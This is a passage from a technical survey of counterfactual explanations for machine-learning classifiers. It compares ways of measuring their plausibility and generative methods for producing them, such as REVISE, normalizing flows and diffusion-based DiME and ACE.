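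These examples were much harder to find, and the changes were visible and meaningful. One change removed the tail of a handwritten "8", and another removed the collar of a pullover. Some examples were not strictly on the manifold, because the generators were imperfect.

Stutz and colleagues argue that such examples are ordinary mistakes on new data. They trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. As the networks made fewer mistakes on new images, attacks along the manifold succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. More data of the same kind corrects the boundary where it crosses the manifold but gives the network no information about the space outside it. In the two-feature example, more training data could correct a boundary that crossed the line at 0.8 instead of 1, but the weight of 3 would remain.

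A realistic counterfactual can therefore still be a mistake, such as an image that any reader would call a "3" but the classifier labels an "8". For this reason, some researchers smooth out the classifier's quirks before they search for counterfactuals.

### Boundary distance and support from data

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, examined where the boundary lies relative to the data as well as its distance from the query. They used large pretrained networks, which they kept fixed, to turn images and texts into latent features, and trained only a linear classifier on top. For each query, they measured the approximate distance to the boundary and the distance to the 20th-nearest real example of the counterfactual class, both in latent space. The shorter the second distance, the more the data support a counterfactual in that area. They then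 searched for a counterfactual within a fixed radius and a fixed number of steps.

Two MNIST classifiers built on different pretrained networks differed in accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the share of queries for which the search changed the classifier's answer differed by 65 points.

Gemou and colleagues also retrained the linear classifier on the same latent features, changing only its random starting weights. With one of the MNIST networks, the share of flipped answers varied by 22 points between runs, while accuracy varied by one point. With a language model that classified film reviews, the share varied by 33 points with no visible difference in accuracy. In the two-feature example, a random starting value likewise changes the closest counterfactual without affecting performance on real data. Gemou and colleagues did not check whether untested weights caused the variation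 in their results. Whatever the cause, routine retraining could change the findings of an audit that uses counterfactuals.

Boundary distance predicted the outcome of the search much better than accuracy did, and adding support from the data improved the predictions further. Gemou and colleagues separated flips that ended near real examples of the new class from flips that ended far from any. Classifiers with more flips overall also had more flips near real examples, so crossing the boundary in this space often led towards real data.

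Another test was to turn an "8" into a "3". The standard search failed and ended 11.3 units from real examples of a "3". With an added term that rewards closeness to such examples, the search changed the classifier's answer to "3" and ended 6.1 units away. The new version also adjusted the step size and the search radius, so the added term may not explain all of the improvement.

These results concern latent features, not pixels. The search produces a list of numbers that may not correspond to any image, and the pictures Gemou and colleagues show are the nearest training images, not counterfactuals. They also used linear classifiers and do not know how far the findings extend to networks trained as a whole.

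### When off-manifold behaviour matters

An off-manifold counterfactual still describes the classifier correctly. The two-feature classifier outputs "yes" just beyond $(0.1, 0.3)$, and it would do so in use if a new sensor or a deliberate attack made the second feature vary. Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for.

The difference between a realistic counterfactual and an adversarial example matters most in debugging. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that reads handwritten digits automatically and pays the sender €5 for every letter it sends to the wrong address. A realistic counterfactual shows the engineers that the network distinguishes a "6" from a "5" by the line at the lower left, which is reassuring. An adversarial example shows that a few stray dots around a "0" can turn it into a "5", which a fraudster could exploit. The engineers need both, although dots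 that work on a digital image may fail after being printed and read by a camera.

Some faults, however, lie on the manifold. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed between hospitals. These markers appear in real images, but a search for the smallest change may never alter them, because a faint speckle over the whole X-ray can flip the network's answer with a smaller change. Delzer and Bender compared several ways of correcting networks that rely on spurious cues. The most consistently effective, which Bender helped develop, adds counterfactual images to the training data.

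Off-manifold behaviour is less useful to somebody who wants advice. If the second feature is always 0 in real life, nobody can follow the suggestion to raise it to 0.3. If people can change it or lie about it, as with the pets, they may get a "yes" without becoming any more likely to repay the loan. In medicine, Laugel and colleagues consider an explanation not supported by real cases useless to a physician and possibly dangerous. Even a realistic counterfactual doesn't guarantee that an applicant will get a loan. Freiesleben points out that she may need five years to reach the required salary, and the bank may then refuse her because of her age or because it has changed its algorithm.

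An off-manifold counterfactual is misleading to someone learning what distinguishes one class from another. Among real inputs, only the first feature separates "yes" from "no", but a person who learned from $(0.1, 0.3)$ would conclude that the second feature matters more.

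## How plausibility is measured

Researchers can only measure plausibility by proxy, and Kenny and Keane note that the field has no agreed benchmark for it. The usual measures rely on stored training images, autoencoders, statistics of a whole set of images, or the classifier itself.

### Distance to real examples

The most direct check is the distance to the nearest training image, which Kenny and Keane compute between latent features instead of pixels. If $z(x)$ is the list of latent features of $x$, the score is

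$$\min_i \ \| z(x') - z(x_i) \|_2$$

over all training images $x_i$, and lower is better. It tests whether the classifier represents the counterfactual much as it represents some real image. A person may see no resemblance, because an adversarial example changes the classifier's answer by changing these very features. The nearest training image can also belong to any class, so a counterfactual that has hardly moved away from the query's class may still score well. A nearest unlike neighbour always scores a perfect 0, since it is itself a training image.

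A given distance also means more in a crowded region than in a sparse one. The local outlier factor allows for this by estimating the density $\rho$ of the data around a point from the distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours $N_k$, and comparing it with the density around those neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x') = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(x')} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x')}.$$

A value near 1 means the counterfactual's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'. A value of 3 means the neighbours' surroundings are on average three times as dense as the counterfactual's, which marks the counterfactual as an outlier. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) uses ten neighbours and pixel distances, and changes the scale so that it centres on 0 and higher values are better.

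Faint speckle barely changes this measure because it is based on pixel distances. The minimal edit worked out earlier for a score of $-1$ moves an image by only 0.36, so the image's distance to any other image changes by at most 0.36. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* that the measure also ignores class labels. A flawless "3" therefore gets a good score even if it is supposed to be an "8".

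Their 2021 paper recommends the trust score instead, which divides an image's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. An image classified as "8" has a trust score of 1.2 if the closest real "8" is 5 units away and the closest other digit is 6 units away. They tested the score by running pictures of clothes through a network trained on MNIST. The network often classified a shirt as an "8" with about 99 per cent confidence, but the clothes had significantly lower trust scores than real digits. An image far from every digit tends to be about equally far from all of them, which brings the ratio close to 1, but an image at distances of 50 and 60 would still score 1.2.

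### Reconstruction by autoencoders

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, introduced two measures, IM1 and IM2, that use the tendency of autoencoders to distort unfamiliar images. For IM1, they train one autoencoder, $A_{c'}$, only on images of the counterfactual class and another, $A_c$, only on images of the original class. Both reconstruct the counterfactual, and IM1 is the ratio of their errors:

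$$\mathrm{IM1} = \frac{\| x' - A_{c'}(x') \|_2^2}{\| x' - A_c(x') \|_2^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the error is 2 for the counterfactual-class autoencoder and 4 for the original-class one, IM1 is 0.5. Lower is better, and a value above 1 means that the original-class autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual more accurately. In one of Van Looveren and Klaise's illustrations, a counterfactual that changed the classifier's prediction from "5" to "3" still looked like a "5" and scored 1.81. A recognisable "6" scored 1.04, so even a good counterfactual can score slightly above 1.

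Errors of 20 and 40 give the same IM1 of 0.5 as errors of 2 and 4, although both autoencoders reconstruct the image ten times as badly. IM1 therefore shows which class an image resembles more but cannot detect that it resembles neither. Reporting the two errors separately would reveal this. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) does so for its own method on MNIST, with errors of 3.37 and 3.32.

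Some digits are also easier to reconstruct than others. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) show a "1" turned into a "7" and into a "0". The two results looked equally realistic to them, but the "7" scored twice as well, perhaps because images with more white pixels produce larger errors.

IM2 compares the counterfactual-class autoencoder with an autoencoder $A$ trained on all classes:

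$$\mathrm{IM2} = \frac{\| A_{c'}(x') - A(x') \|_2^2}{\| x' \|_1 + \epsilon}.$$

A low IM2 is meant to show that the counterfactual fits its new class as well as it fits the data overall, but the numerator compares the two reconstructions only with each other. If both autoencoders turned an image of static into the same blur, IM2 would be 0, the best possible score.

Mahajan and colleagues criticise IM2's denominator, which is the sum of the pixel values. On a scale where black is 0, doubling an image's brightness halves its IM2 if the reconstructions differ by the same amount. Their own method scored about 0.012, against 0.129 for the best published alternative, and they could not tell whether its images were better or just had a larger denominator. Kenny and Keane dropped IM2 from their comparison of counterfactual methods because of this criticism. Hvilshøj and colleagues also found that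 an almost black image scored better than a legible "8", probably because it contained so little to reconstruct.

### Measures for sets of images

Substitutability tests whether counterfactuals can replace real training data. Kenny and Keane took all the counterfactuals a method produced, labelled each with its counterfactual class, and used them to train a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar stored ones. They then tested this classifier on real digits. When trained on the original training set, the classifier is about 97 per cent accurate, so a method whose counterfactuals lead to half that accuracy receives a score of 50 per cent.

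This measure does penalise invisible edits, because training the new classifier on a "3" labelled "8" makes it more likely to label other "3"s as "8". It works on MNIST partly because the digits are centred, which makes pixel-by-pixel comparison meaningful. The score also depends on the baseline. The 2022 paper by Delaney and colleagues used only 50 counterfactuals per method, and its baseline was the 75.57 per cent accuracy obtained with 50 typical real digits. An accuracy of 38 per cent would therefore score about 50 per cent in that paper but only 39 per cent in Kenny and Keane's.

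For photographs, the standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance, which researchers originally used to evaluate generators. A pretrained network called Inception converts two sets of images into features. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ as the average features of the two sets and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ as their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together, the distance is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \| \mu_1 - \mu_2 \|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl( \Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2} \bigr).$$

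With a single feature, this reduces to $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations, so two sets with the same mean and standard deviation are at distance 0.

The formula has no term for any individual image. If a thousand users each received somebody else's counterfactual, the distance would be the same, and one very implausible image among a thousand plausible ones would barely change it. Each user sees only one counterfactual, and the distance does not measure whether that one is plausible.

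*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* compares the counterfactuals with the queries themselves, which favours small edits.

A method that returned every query unchanged would score a perfect 0 under the procedure in that 2023 paper. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes this bias and uses a remedy from Jeanneret and colleagues. The remedy is to split the dataset in two, compare the counterfactuals for each half with the unedited images of the other half, and average the two distances. This removes the advantage of reproducing the same images. Invisible edits can still score well, because the edited images are almost as varied and realistic as real ones.

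### Where the measures disagree

Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest also checking counterfactuals with a second classifier, which they call the oracle. The oracle score is the share of counterfactuals that both classifiers put in the same class. It relies on the assumption that invisible edits exploit the quirks of one network and will not fool another. However, some adversarial examples fool several networks. A low score can also mean that the first classifier has learned something odd that the second has not, and a faithful counterfactual should reveal this.

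They compared the measures on three methods: Wachter and colleagues' gradient search; Van Looveren and Klaise's search, which steers towards typical examples of the new class; and their own normalizing flow. On MNIST the methods changed one digit into another, and on photographs of faces they added or removed makeup. Lower values are better in every column except the last.

| Images and method | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | Fréchet distance | Oracle score |
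|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, gradient search | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50 | 73% |
| Digits, search towards typical examples | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308 | 38% |
| Digits, normalizing flow | 0.88 | 0.17 | 91 | 93% |
| Faces, gradient search | 0.98 | 0.47 | 206 | 83% |
| Faces, search towards typical examples | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484 | 33% |
| Faces, normalizing flow | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98 | 90% |

Hvilshøj and colleagues thought the flow's images looked the most realistic on both datasets. On the digits, the flow also scores best on IM1 and IM2, but the gradient search has the best Fréchet distance. On the faces, the flow has the best Fréchet distance, but it scores worst on IM1 and IM2, which differ little between the methods. Only the oracle score ranks the flow first on both datasets.

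The comparison is better evidence about the measures than about the methods. The researchers made the visual judgements themselves, and one of the methods is their own. Some of the differences may also come from the classifiers, because the flow explains its own classifications, whereas the other two methods explain a separate network.

IM2 also depends on the scale of the pixel values. When Hvilshøj and colleagues repeated the digit test with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 instead of $-0.5$ to 0.5, the flow's IM2 rose from 0.17 to 1.47 (again multiplied by 100). It was still the best of the three on that scale, but comparing it with a score of 0.53 from a paper that used the other scale would wrongly suggest that the flow did worse.

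### Confidence under dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs the same image through the network many times, 1,000 in Kenny and Keane's experiments. Each run $t$ gives a probability $p_t$ for the counterfactual class, and the two scores are the mean and the spread of these probabilities:

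$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - \bar{p})^2}.$$

Researchers take a high mean and a low spread as signs that the training data support the classification. The method needs a network with dropout layers.

A minimal edit stops just across the decision boundary, so its mean will be about 0.5 however realistic the image is. The two minimal-edit methods in Kenny and Keane's comparison scored 0.52 and 0.50 on MNIST. A real handwritten digit halfway between a "3" and an "8" could score just as low.

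A high mean probability does not prove plausibility either. Suppose the two-feature classifier converts its score $s(x) = x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$ into a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The realistic input $(1.1, 0)$ then has a score of 0.1 and a probability of 0.52, while the input $(0, 2)$, which is unlike anything in the training data, has a score of 5 and a probability of 0.99.

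Kenny and Keane found that on MNIST the dropout mean rose as the latent distance to the nearest training image fell, with a correlation of $-0.8$. Both measures depend on the same network's features, so this correlation is weaker support for either one than it seems.

### Withholding an explanation

A probability near 0.5 can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when real examples of two classes overlap. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. To separate them, researchers can train several classifiers and see whether they agree. With $H$ for entropy, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two classes and 0 for a certain answer, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the formula

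$$\text{epistemic} = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Bigr) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

for $K$ classifiers, where the first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the aleatoric part.

The three versions of the two-feature classifier have untested weights of 3, 0 and $-3$. At $(1.1, 0)$ all three give a probability of 0.52, so the total uncertainty is almost 1 bit and none of it is epistemic. At $(0, 2)$ they give 0.99, 0.27 and 0.001, so the total is again about 1 bit, but 0.68 bits of it are epistemic. Unlike the dropout mean, epistemic uncertainty is high for the unrealistic input and not for the borderline one.

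Zhu and colleagues propose withholding an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user that the model lacks training for this case. They apply this rule to the query, not the counterfactual, so it guards against explaining a classification that had little basis. The counterfactual is always a real image because it is the nearest unlike neighbour.

For the MNIST test, they trained a small network on only 2,000 images to limit its accuracy. They then estimated the epistemic uncertainty of each test image from its nearest neighbours in latent space. In this version, the neighbours provide evidence for particular digits, and any remaining belief is assigned to larger sets of digits. Belief in a set of $n$ digits is weighted by $\log_2 n$ bits, so the uncertainty ranges from 0, when all belief is in single digits, to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, when all belief is in the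 full set of ten digits.

Zhu and colleagues report that a lower threshold leads to more rejections, which is true by definition. They also show the most uncertain test image with its counterfactual, and judge that a user would learn nothing from the pair. This is a single example, chosen because it was extreme. They did not check whether the rejected explanations were worse on average than the others, or test the rule on users.

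They also suggest preferring counterfactuals to other explanations when aleatoric uncertainty is high, because an example of another class should then be close by. On ten tabular datasets, higher aleatoric uncertainty, estimated from nearest neighbours, was associated with closer counterfactuals, with rank correlations between $-0.45$ and $-0.89$. Much of this association follows from how the estimate is defined, since a query whose neighbours belong to several classes must have a neighbour from another class. With uncertainty estimated by a random forest, the correlations were mostly weaker, and on two datasets they were positive.

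Applying the threshold to the counterfactual itself would test plausibility more directly, and would reject $(0, 2)$ while keeping $(1.1, 0)$. The 2021 paper by Delaney and colleagues mentions a method that goes further by reducing both kinds of uncertainty during the search. But reducing aleatoric uncertainty moves the counterfactual away from the decision boundary, and so usually further from the query.

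## The view that a counterfactual must look like real data

Van Looveren and Klaise illustrate the case for realism with house prices. Suppose a model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms to its description pushes the valuation above that figure. Because only the number of bedrooms has changed, the edited house is close to the original and still fairly close to houses in general. But it is unlike the houses that the model values above £500,000, because its floor area is typical of a cheaper house. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore think the edited house explains little, even though the edit is minimal.

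Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) make a similar point in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* about a client whom a bank has refused credit. A higher income might be the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but clients in her circumstances may rarely get such a rise. Among the changes that similar clients do make, the smallest that would reverse the decision might be to repay a little more each month.

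Delaney and colleagues add an argument from psychology. Psychologists have mostly treated plausibility as consistency with what a person already knows about a subject, and have seldom equated it with similarity to the facts. (The experiments that Kuhl and colleagues cite are an exception.)

None of these researchers has given up on closeness. Joshi and colleagues still want the nearest input that gets the desired decision, but only among inputs that are likely enough:

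$$\arg\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = c' \ \text{ and } \ p(x') > \tau .$$

Here $p$ is the density of the real data and $\tau$ is a threshold. Nobody knows $p$, so every method has to replace the last condition with something it can compute.

### Penalties for unrealistic images

The simplest replacement is an extra term in the minimal-edit loss. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adds one in its Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). The idea for the method comes from medicine, where a doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia because the patient has a cough and a fever but no sputum or chills. The missing symptoms are called pertinent negatives. In one of the paper's images, the pertinent negative for a "3" is a small horizontal line at the top, which would have made the network answer "5". Adding this line to the query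 produces a counterfactual. CEM also finds the pertinent positive, the smallest part of the digit that is enough for the network to give the same answer.

Let $g_i(x')$ be the network's score for class $i$, let $\delta$ be the change to the query, so that $x' = x + \delta$, and let $A$ be an autoencoder trained on all classes. To find a pertinent negative, CEM solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \alpha \max\Bigl(g_c(x') - \max_{i \neq c} g_i(x'),\ -\kappa\Bigr) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x' - A(x')\|_2^2 .$$

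The first term is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and it stops falling once another class leads by $\kappa$. The next two terms, the Manhattan and squared Euclidean distances, keep the change small and confined to few pixels. The last term is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which tends to be large for images unlike the training data.

The search starts from an unchanged query and takes 1,000 gradient steps. After each step it sets very small pixel changes to zero, shrinks the others slightly, and discards any change that would darken a pixel, since a pertinent negative may only add to the digit. Dhurandhar and colleagues repeat this nine times with different values of $\alpha$, multiplying $\alpha$ by ten whenever a round fails to change the class. They keep the smallest change that succeeded.

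The two-feature classifier from earlier, with the score $x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$, shows what the autoencoder term does. All real data have $x_2 = 0$, so a good autoencoder would reconstruct $(x_1, x_2)$ as $(x_1, 0)$, with a squared error of $x_2^2$. Without the penalty, the closest point on the decision boundary to the query $(0, 0)$ was $(0.1, 0.3)$. With squared Euclidean distance plus $\gamma x_2^2$, the cheapest point on the boundary is

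$$\left(\frac{1 + \gamma}{10 + \gamma},\ \frac{3}{10 + \gamma}\right).$$

At $\gamma = 100$, the weight that Dhurandhar and colleagues used, this is $(0.92, 0.03)$, which is almost on the line of real data.

On MNIST, the researchers explained a network with 99.4 per cent accuracy and compared pertinent negatives found with and without the autoencoder. With the autoencoder, the added strokes were often bolder and easier to read, such as the line that closes a "4" into a "9", but the evidence is a set of example images that the researchers picked. They also tested a network that rates the fraud risk of invoices (tabular data), and experts accepted its pertinent negatives for 94.7 per cent of 45 invoices. That test did not use an autoencoder, so it did not measure the benefit of realism.

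Because a pertinent negative can only add strokes, CEM can turn a "3" into an "8" but not an "8" into a "3". More seriously, the autoencoder term does not depend on class. In the two-feature example, the penalty is zero everywhere on the line, whether the input resembles a real "yes" or a real "no". This loss produced Van Looveren and Klaise's image that the classifier labelled "3" even though it still looked like a "5".

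Their remedy is a term that pulls the counterfactual towards typical members of another class. They call the target a prototype, and find it as follows:

1. Run the classifier on a sample of training images and group them by predicted class.
2. Convert each image into a code $E(x)$ with the first half of an autoencoder, the encoder.
3. In each class other than the query's, take the $K$ images whose codes are nearest to the query's code (five on MNIST) and average their codes. This average is the class's prototype.
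4. Make the class with the nearest prototype the counterfactual class.
5. Minimise a loss like CEM's with the added term $\theta\,\|E(x') - \text{prototype}\|_2^2$, letting pixels darken as well as brighten.

Suppose the prototype for "yes" in the two-feature example is the real input $(2, 0)$, and the encoder returns only the first feature. If the loss consists of just squared distance and the prototype term, its minimum is at $x_1 = 2\theta/(1 + \theta)$ and $x_2 = 0$. With $\theta = 3$, that is $(1.5, 0)$, which is across the boundary and exactly on the line. The classifier's misleading weight of 3 does not affect this result because the loss does not include the classifier's score.

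Van Looveren and Klaise tried dropping the prediction term in this way, partly to save time. If only a classifier's outputs are available, estimating one gradient for an MNIST image takes two calls to the classifier per pixel, or 1,568 in total. Without the prediction term, one call per step is enough to check whether the class has changed. They compared six losses, running 1,500 searches with each. IM1 is their ratio of reconstruction errors, and lower values are better.

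| Terms in the loss besides distance | Seconds per search | Gradient steps | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 13.1 | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Prediction, autoencoder | 8.4 | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Prediction, prototype | 3.1 | 835 | 1.16 |
| Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.3 | 497 | 1.21 |
| Prototype | 1.9 | 777 | 1.10 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 4.0 | 1,116 | 1.19 |

The prototype improved IM1 about twice as much as the autoencoder did, and the search that never used the classifier's score did best. Even that search's average IM1 stayed above 1, which slightly favours the original class. The researchers also devised IM1 themselves, and their method did worst on Hvilshøj and colleagues' oracle score.

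In a test on tabular data, more realistic counterfactuals were less simple. The classifier labelled tumours as benign or malignant from measurements of cell nuclei, including the mean and the worst value of each property. The search changed the fewest values when its loss had no prototype term. With the prototype, it more often changed several values of the same property together. Van Looveren and Klaise find this sensible, since a larger worst radius usually comes with a larger mean radius.

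Penalties raise the loss for unrealistic images but don't rule them out, and someone has to choose the penalty weights. If a faint speckle lowers the prediction term by more than it raises the penalty, the search may still return the speckled image.

### Searching a generator's codes

Joshi and colleagues instead confine the search to images that a generator can produce. Their method, REVISE, uses a variational autoencoder trained on the same data as the classifier. If $G(z)$ is the image that the autoencoder produces from the code $z$, REVISE solves

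$$\min_z\ \ell\bigl(g(G(z)),\, c'\bigr) + \lambda\, d\bigl(x,\, G(z)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's output is from the counterfactual class. The weight $\lambda$ applies to the distance here, so raising it keeps the result closer to the query, the reverse of its effect in Wachter and colleagues' loss. The search has four steps:

1. Encode the query to get a starting code.
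2. Turn the code into an image and run the classifier on it.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the code, and move the code slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the class changes, then return the image.

In the two-feature example, a perfect generator would turn a single number $z$ into the input $(z, 0)$. The score is then $z - 1$, so the weight of 3 has no effect and the search ends at $(1, 0)$.

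REVISE was designed for people who want a different decision, and Joshi and colleagues tested it partly on tabular data about credit card clients. For one client whom a classifier predicted would default, an older method for linear classifiers recommended raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing marital status. REVISE, applied to a neural network, spread smaller changes over many features. But it suggested a latest bill of about 2,060 and a highest bill in the past six months of about 1,549, which is impossible, as Joshi and colleagues point out. Such errors can occur because a generator learns which values usually go together but isn't constrained to follow rules that always hold.

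They also tested REVISE on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They trained two classifiers to distinguish black from blond hair, one on data in which all the black-haired people were men and all the blond people were women. They then used REVISE to change the hair colour and checked whether a separate gender classifier changed its prediction. The prediction changed for 43 per cent of the faces with one hair classifier and 17 per cent with the other. According to the main text, the higher figure is for the classifier trained on the skewed data, which would mean that REVISE had exposed a spurious cue. The appendix swaps the descriptions of the two training sets, so this result is hard to rely on.

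REVISE's results depend heavily on its generator. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) used REVISE to turn a "9" into a "4". The result was convincing with a good variational autoencoder but was not a valid counterfactual with a weak one. *Clarity* (2022) found REVISE's images generally better and less noisy than those from searches over pixels, but still unrealistic in some cases. It suggests averaging the prediction loss over several classifiers so that the search avoids images on which they disagree.

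A small change to the code can also alter many pixels, so the result may differ from the query in ways unrelated to the decision. Some differences exist before the search begins, because the autoencoder does not reconstruct the query exactly. The search also sometimes finds no counterfactual. Delaney and colleagues cite earlier tests in which REVISE failed on 22 per cent of MNIST images. Kenny and Keane's method, PIECE, also uses a generator, but selects its changes by identifying unusual latent features.

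### Changing coordinates with a normalizing flow

Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues avoid the reconstruction problem in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (2022) by using a normalizing flow, whose steps are exactly reversible. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth, reversible change of coordinates.) Their method maps the query to the flow's latent coordinates, follows the gradient there until the classifier assigns the counterfactual class a high probability, and converts the result back into an image.

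This helps, even though the flow can represent every possible image, including the speckled ones, because of how the flow stretches space. During training it learns to give the data roughly the same spread in every latent direction. One unit of latent distance therefore corresponds to a large change in the image in directions where real images vary a lot, and a tiny change where they hardly vary.

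Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent number. By the chain rule, the gradient in latent coordinates is $J^\top \nabla_x g$. A step of size $\eta$ along it changes the image by approximately

$$\Delta x \approx J\,\Delta z = \eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x g .$$

The stretching therefore enters twice, once when the gradient is converted into latent coordinates and once when the step is converted back.

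Suppose that in the two-feature example the second feature varies slightly around 0 in real data, with a standard deviation of 0.01, while the first has a standard deviation of 1. The flow then turns the latent point $(z_1, z_2)$ into the input $(z_1,\ 0.01 z_2)$. The ordinary gradient of the score is $(1, 3)$, which points mostly away from the data. In latent coordinates it becomes $(1, 0.03)$, and the resulting step in the original space is proportional to $(1, 0.0003)$. This shrinks the relative size of the off-manifold part by a factor of 10,000. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the search crosses the boundary at about $(0.999, 0.0003)$.

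Dombrowski and colleagues proved more generally that the off-manifold part of each gradient step vanishes as the layer of data around the manifold becomes thinner. This is their main contribution, because it explains why searching in a generator's coordinates works. They extended the argument approximately to generators with short codes, such as the one in REVISE.

The proof applies to a well-trained flow and small steps. Off-manifold images remain in the search space, and a real flow only approximates the distribution of the data. Bender and colleagues add that the method does not limit how many features change. The method also does not protect against quirks of the classifier that lie along the manifold, since the flow leaves those directions open. The best comparative evidence for flows is the high oracle score in Hvilshøj and colleagues' test, where the flow was used to explain its own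 classifications.

### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models made realistic counterfactuals possible for photographs. To use one, a method first mixes the query with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\; x + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\; \varepsilon .$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. A moderate noise level removes the photograph's details but preserves its layout. Without guidance, the diffusion model would fill in new details and return an image similar to the query, usually in the same class, so the classifier's gradient has to steer the model towards the counterfactual class.

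The difficulty is that an ordinary classifier has never seen noisy images, so its gradient on them is unreliable. Guillaume Jeanneret and colleagues solved this in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which introduced the method DiME. At each noise level, DiME does the following:

1. Run the diffusion model all the way down to a clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on this clean image. The loss rewards the counterfactual class and penalises distance from the query.
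3. Return to the noisy image, remove one step of noise, and shift the result in the direction that lowers the loss.

The classifier therefore receives only clean images, but producing them is slow. Starting from level 60, DiME needs $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ denoising steps just to obtain them. A later version, FastDiME, estimates the clean image in a single step, and *CounterFlow* reports a speed-up of about twenty times.

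A gradient computed on a clean image can still point towards an adversarial change. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), by Maximilian Augustin and colleagues, introduces DVCE, which adds a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. The gradients of such classifiers tend to correspond to changes that people can see. DVCE starts from a partly noised query, as DiME does, and compares the two classifiers' gradients at each step. It uses the robust classifier's gradient if that is within a fixed angle of the other classifier's gradient. Otherwise, it uses the closest direction within that angle.

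In the two-feature example, the explained classifier's gradient is $(1, 3)$, and a robust classifier might have the gradient $(1, 0)$. The angle between them is about 72 degrees. With a limit of 30 degrees, DVCE would move in a direction 42 degrees from the line of real data instead of 72, but the diffusion model would still have to correct the remaining deviation caused by the explained classifier. DVCE also needs a robust classifier for the same classes, which may not exist, and its images partly reflect what that second classifier has learned.

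Jeanneret and colleagues took another route in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), whose method is called ACE. They run an adversarial attack, but with the diffusion model placed in front of the classifier. Let $D(x')$ be the result of adding a fixed amount of noise to $x'$ and removing it again. ACE searches for

$$\min_{x'}\ \ell\bigl(g(D(x')),\, c'\bigr) + \lambda\, d(x, x') .$$

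By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $x'$ is $J_D^\top \nabla g$, where $J_D$ measures how much each pixel of the cleaned image depends on each pixel of $x'$. Adding and then removing noise removes a faint speckle, so changing the speckle in $x'$ hardly affects $D(x')$, and the speckle's contribution to the gradient is close to zero. If $D$ kept the first feature of the two-feature example and reduced the second to a hundredth, the gradient would change from $(1, 3)$ to $(1, 0.03)$. ACE is known for this filtering. It adds fresh noise at the same level to the current image at every iteration, whereas DiME and DVCE add noise to the query only once, at the start.

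Even a filtered search alters parts of the photograph that are irrelevant to the class, because the diffusion model redraws fine detail everywhere. ACE therefore ends with a repainting stage, which marks the pixels that have changed most and runs the diffusion model once more. At each step of this run, ACE keeps the new content inside the marked region and replaces everything outside it with the query at the same noise level. The finished image matches the query outside the region, and the diffusion model blends the edges.

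Repainting makes it much easier to see what has changed, but it happens after the search. If the classifier also relied on a faint change elsewhere in the image, restoring those pixels can weaken or undo the effect. Bender and colleagues repaint at every step in their own method so that the search takes the restoration into account.

Bender and colleagues found that ACE and DiME changed the classifier's prediction in at least 99 per cent of cases on smiling and unsmiling faces from CelebA. Diffusion methods also work on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, although *CounterFlow* notes that Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on only three pairs of those classes. Diffusion methods are still slow, and like flows they don't address quirks along the manifold. Critics also object that such a capable generator can hide the classifier's faults.

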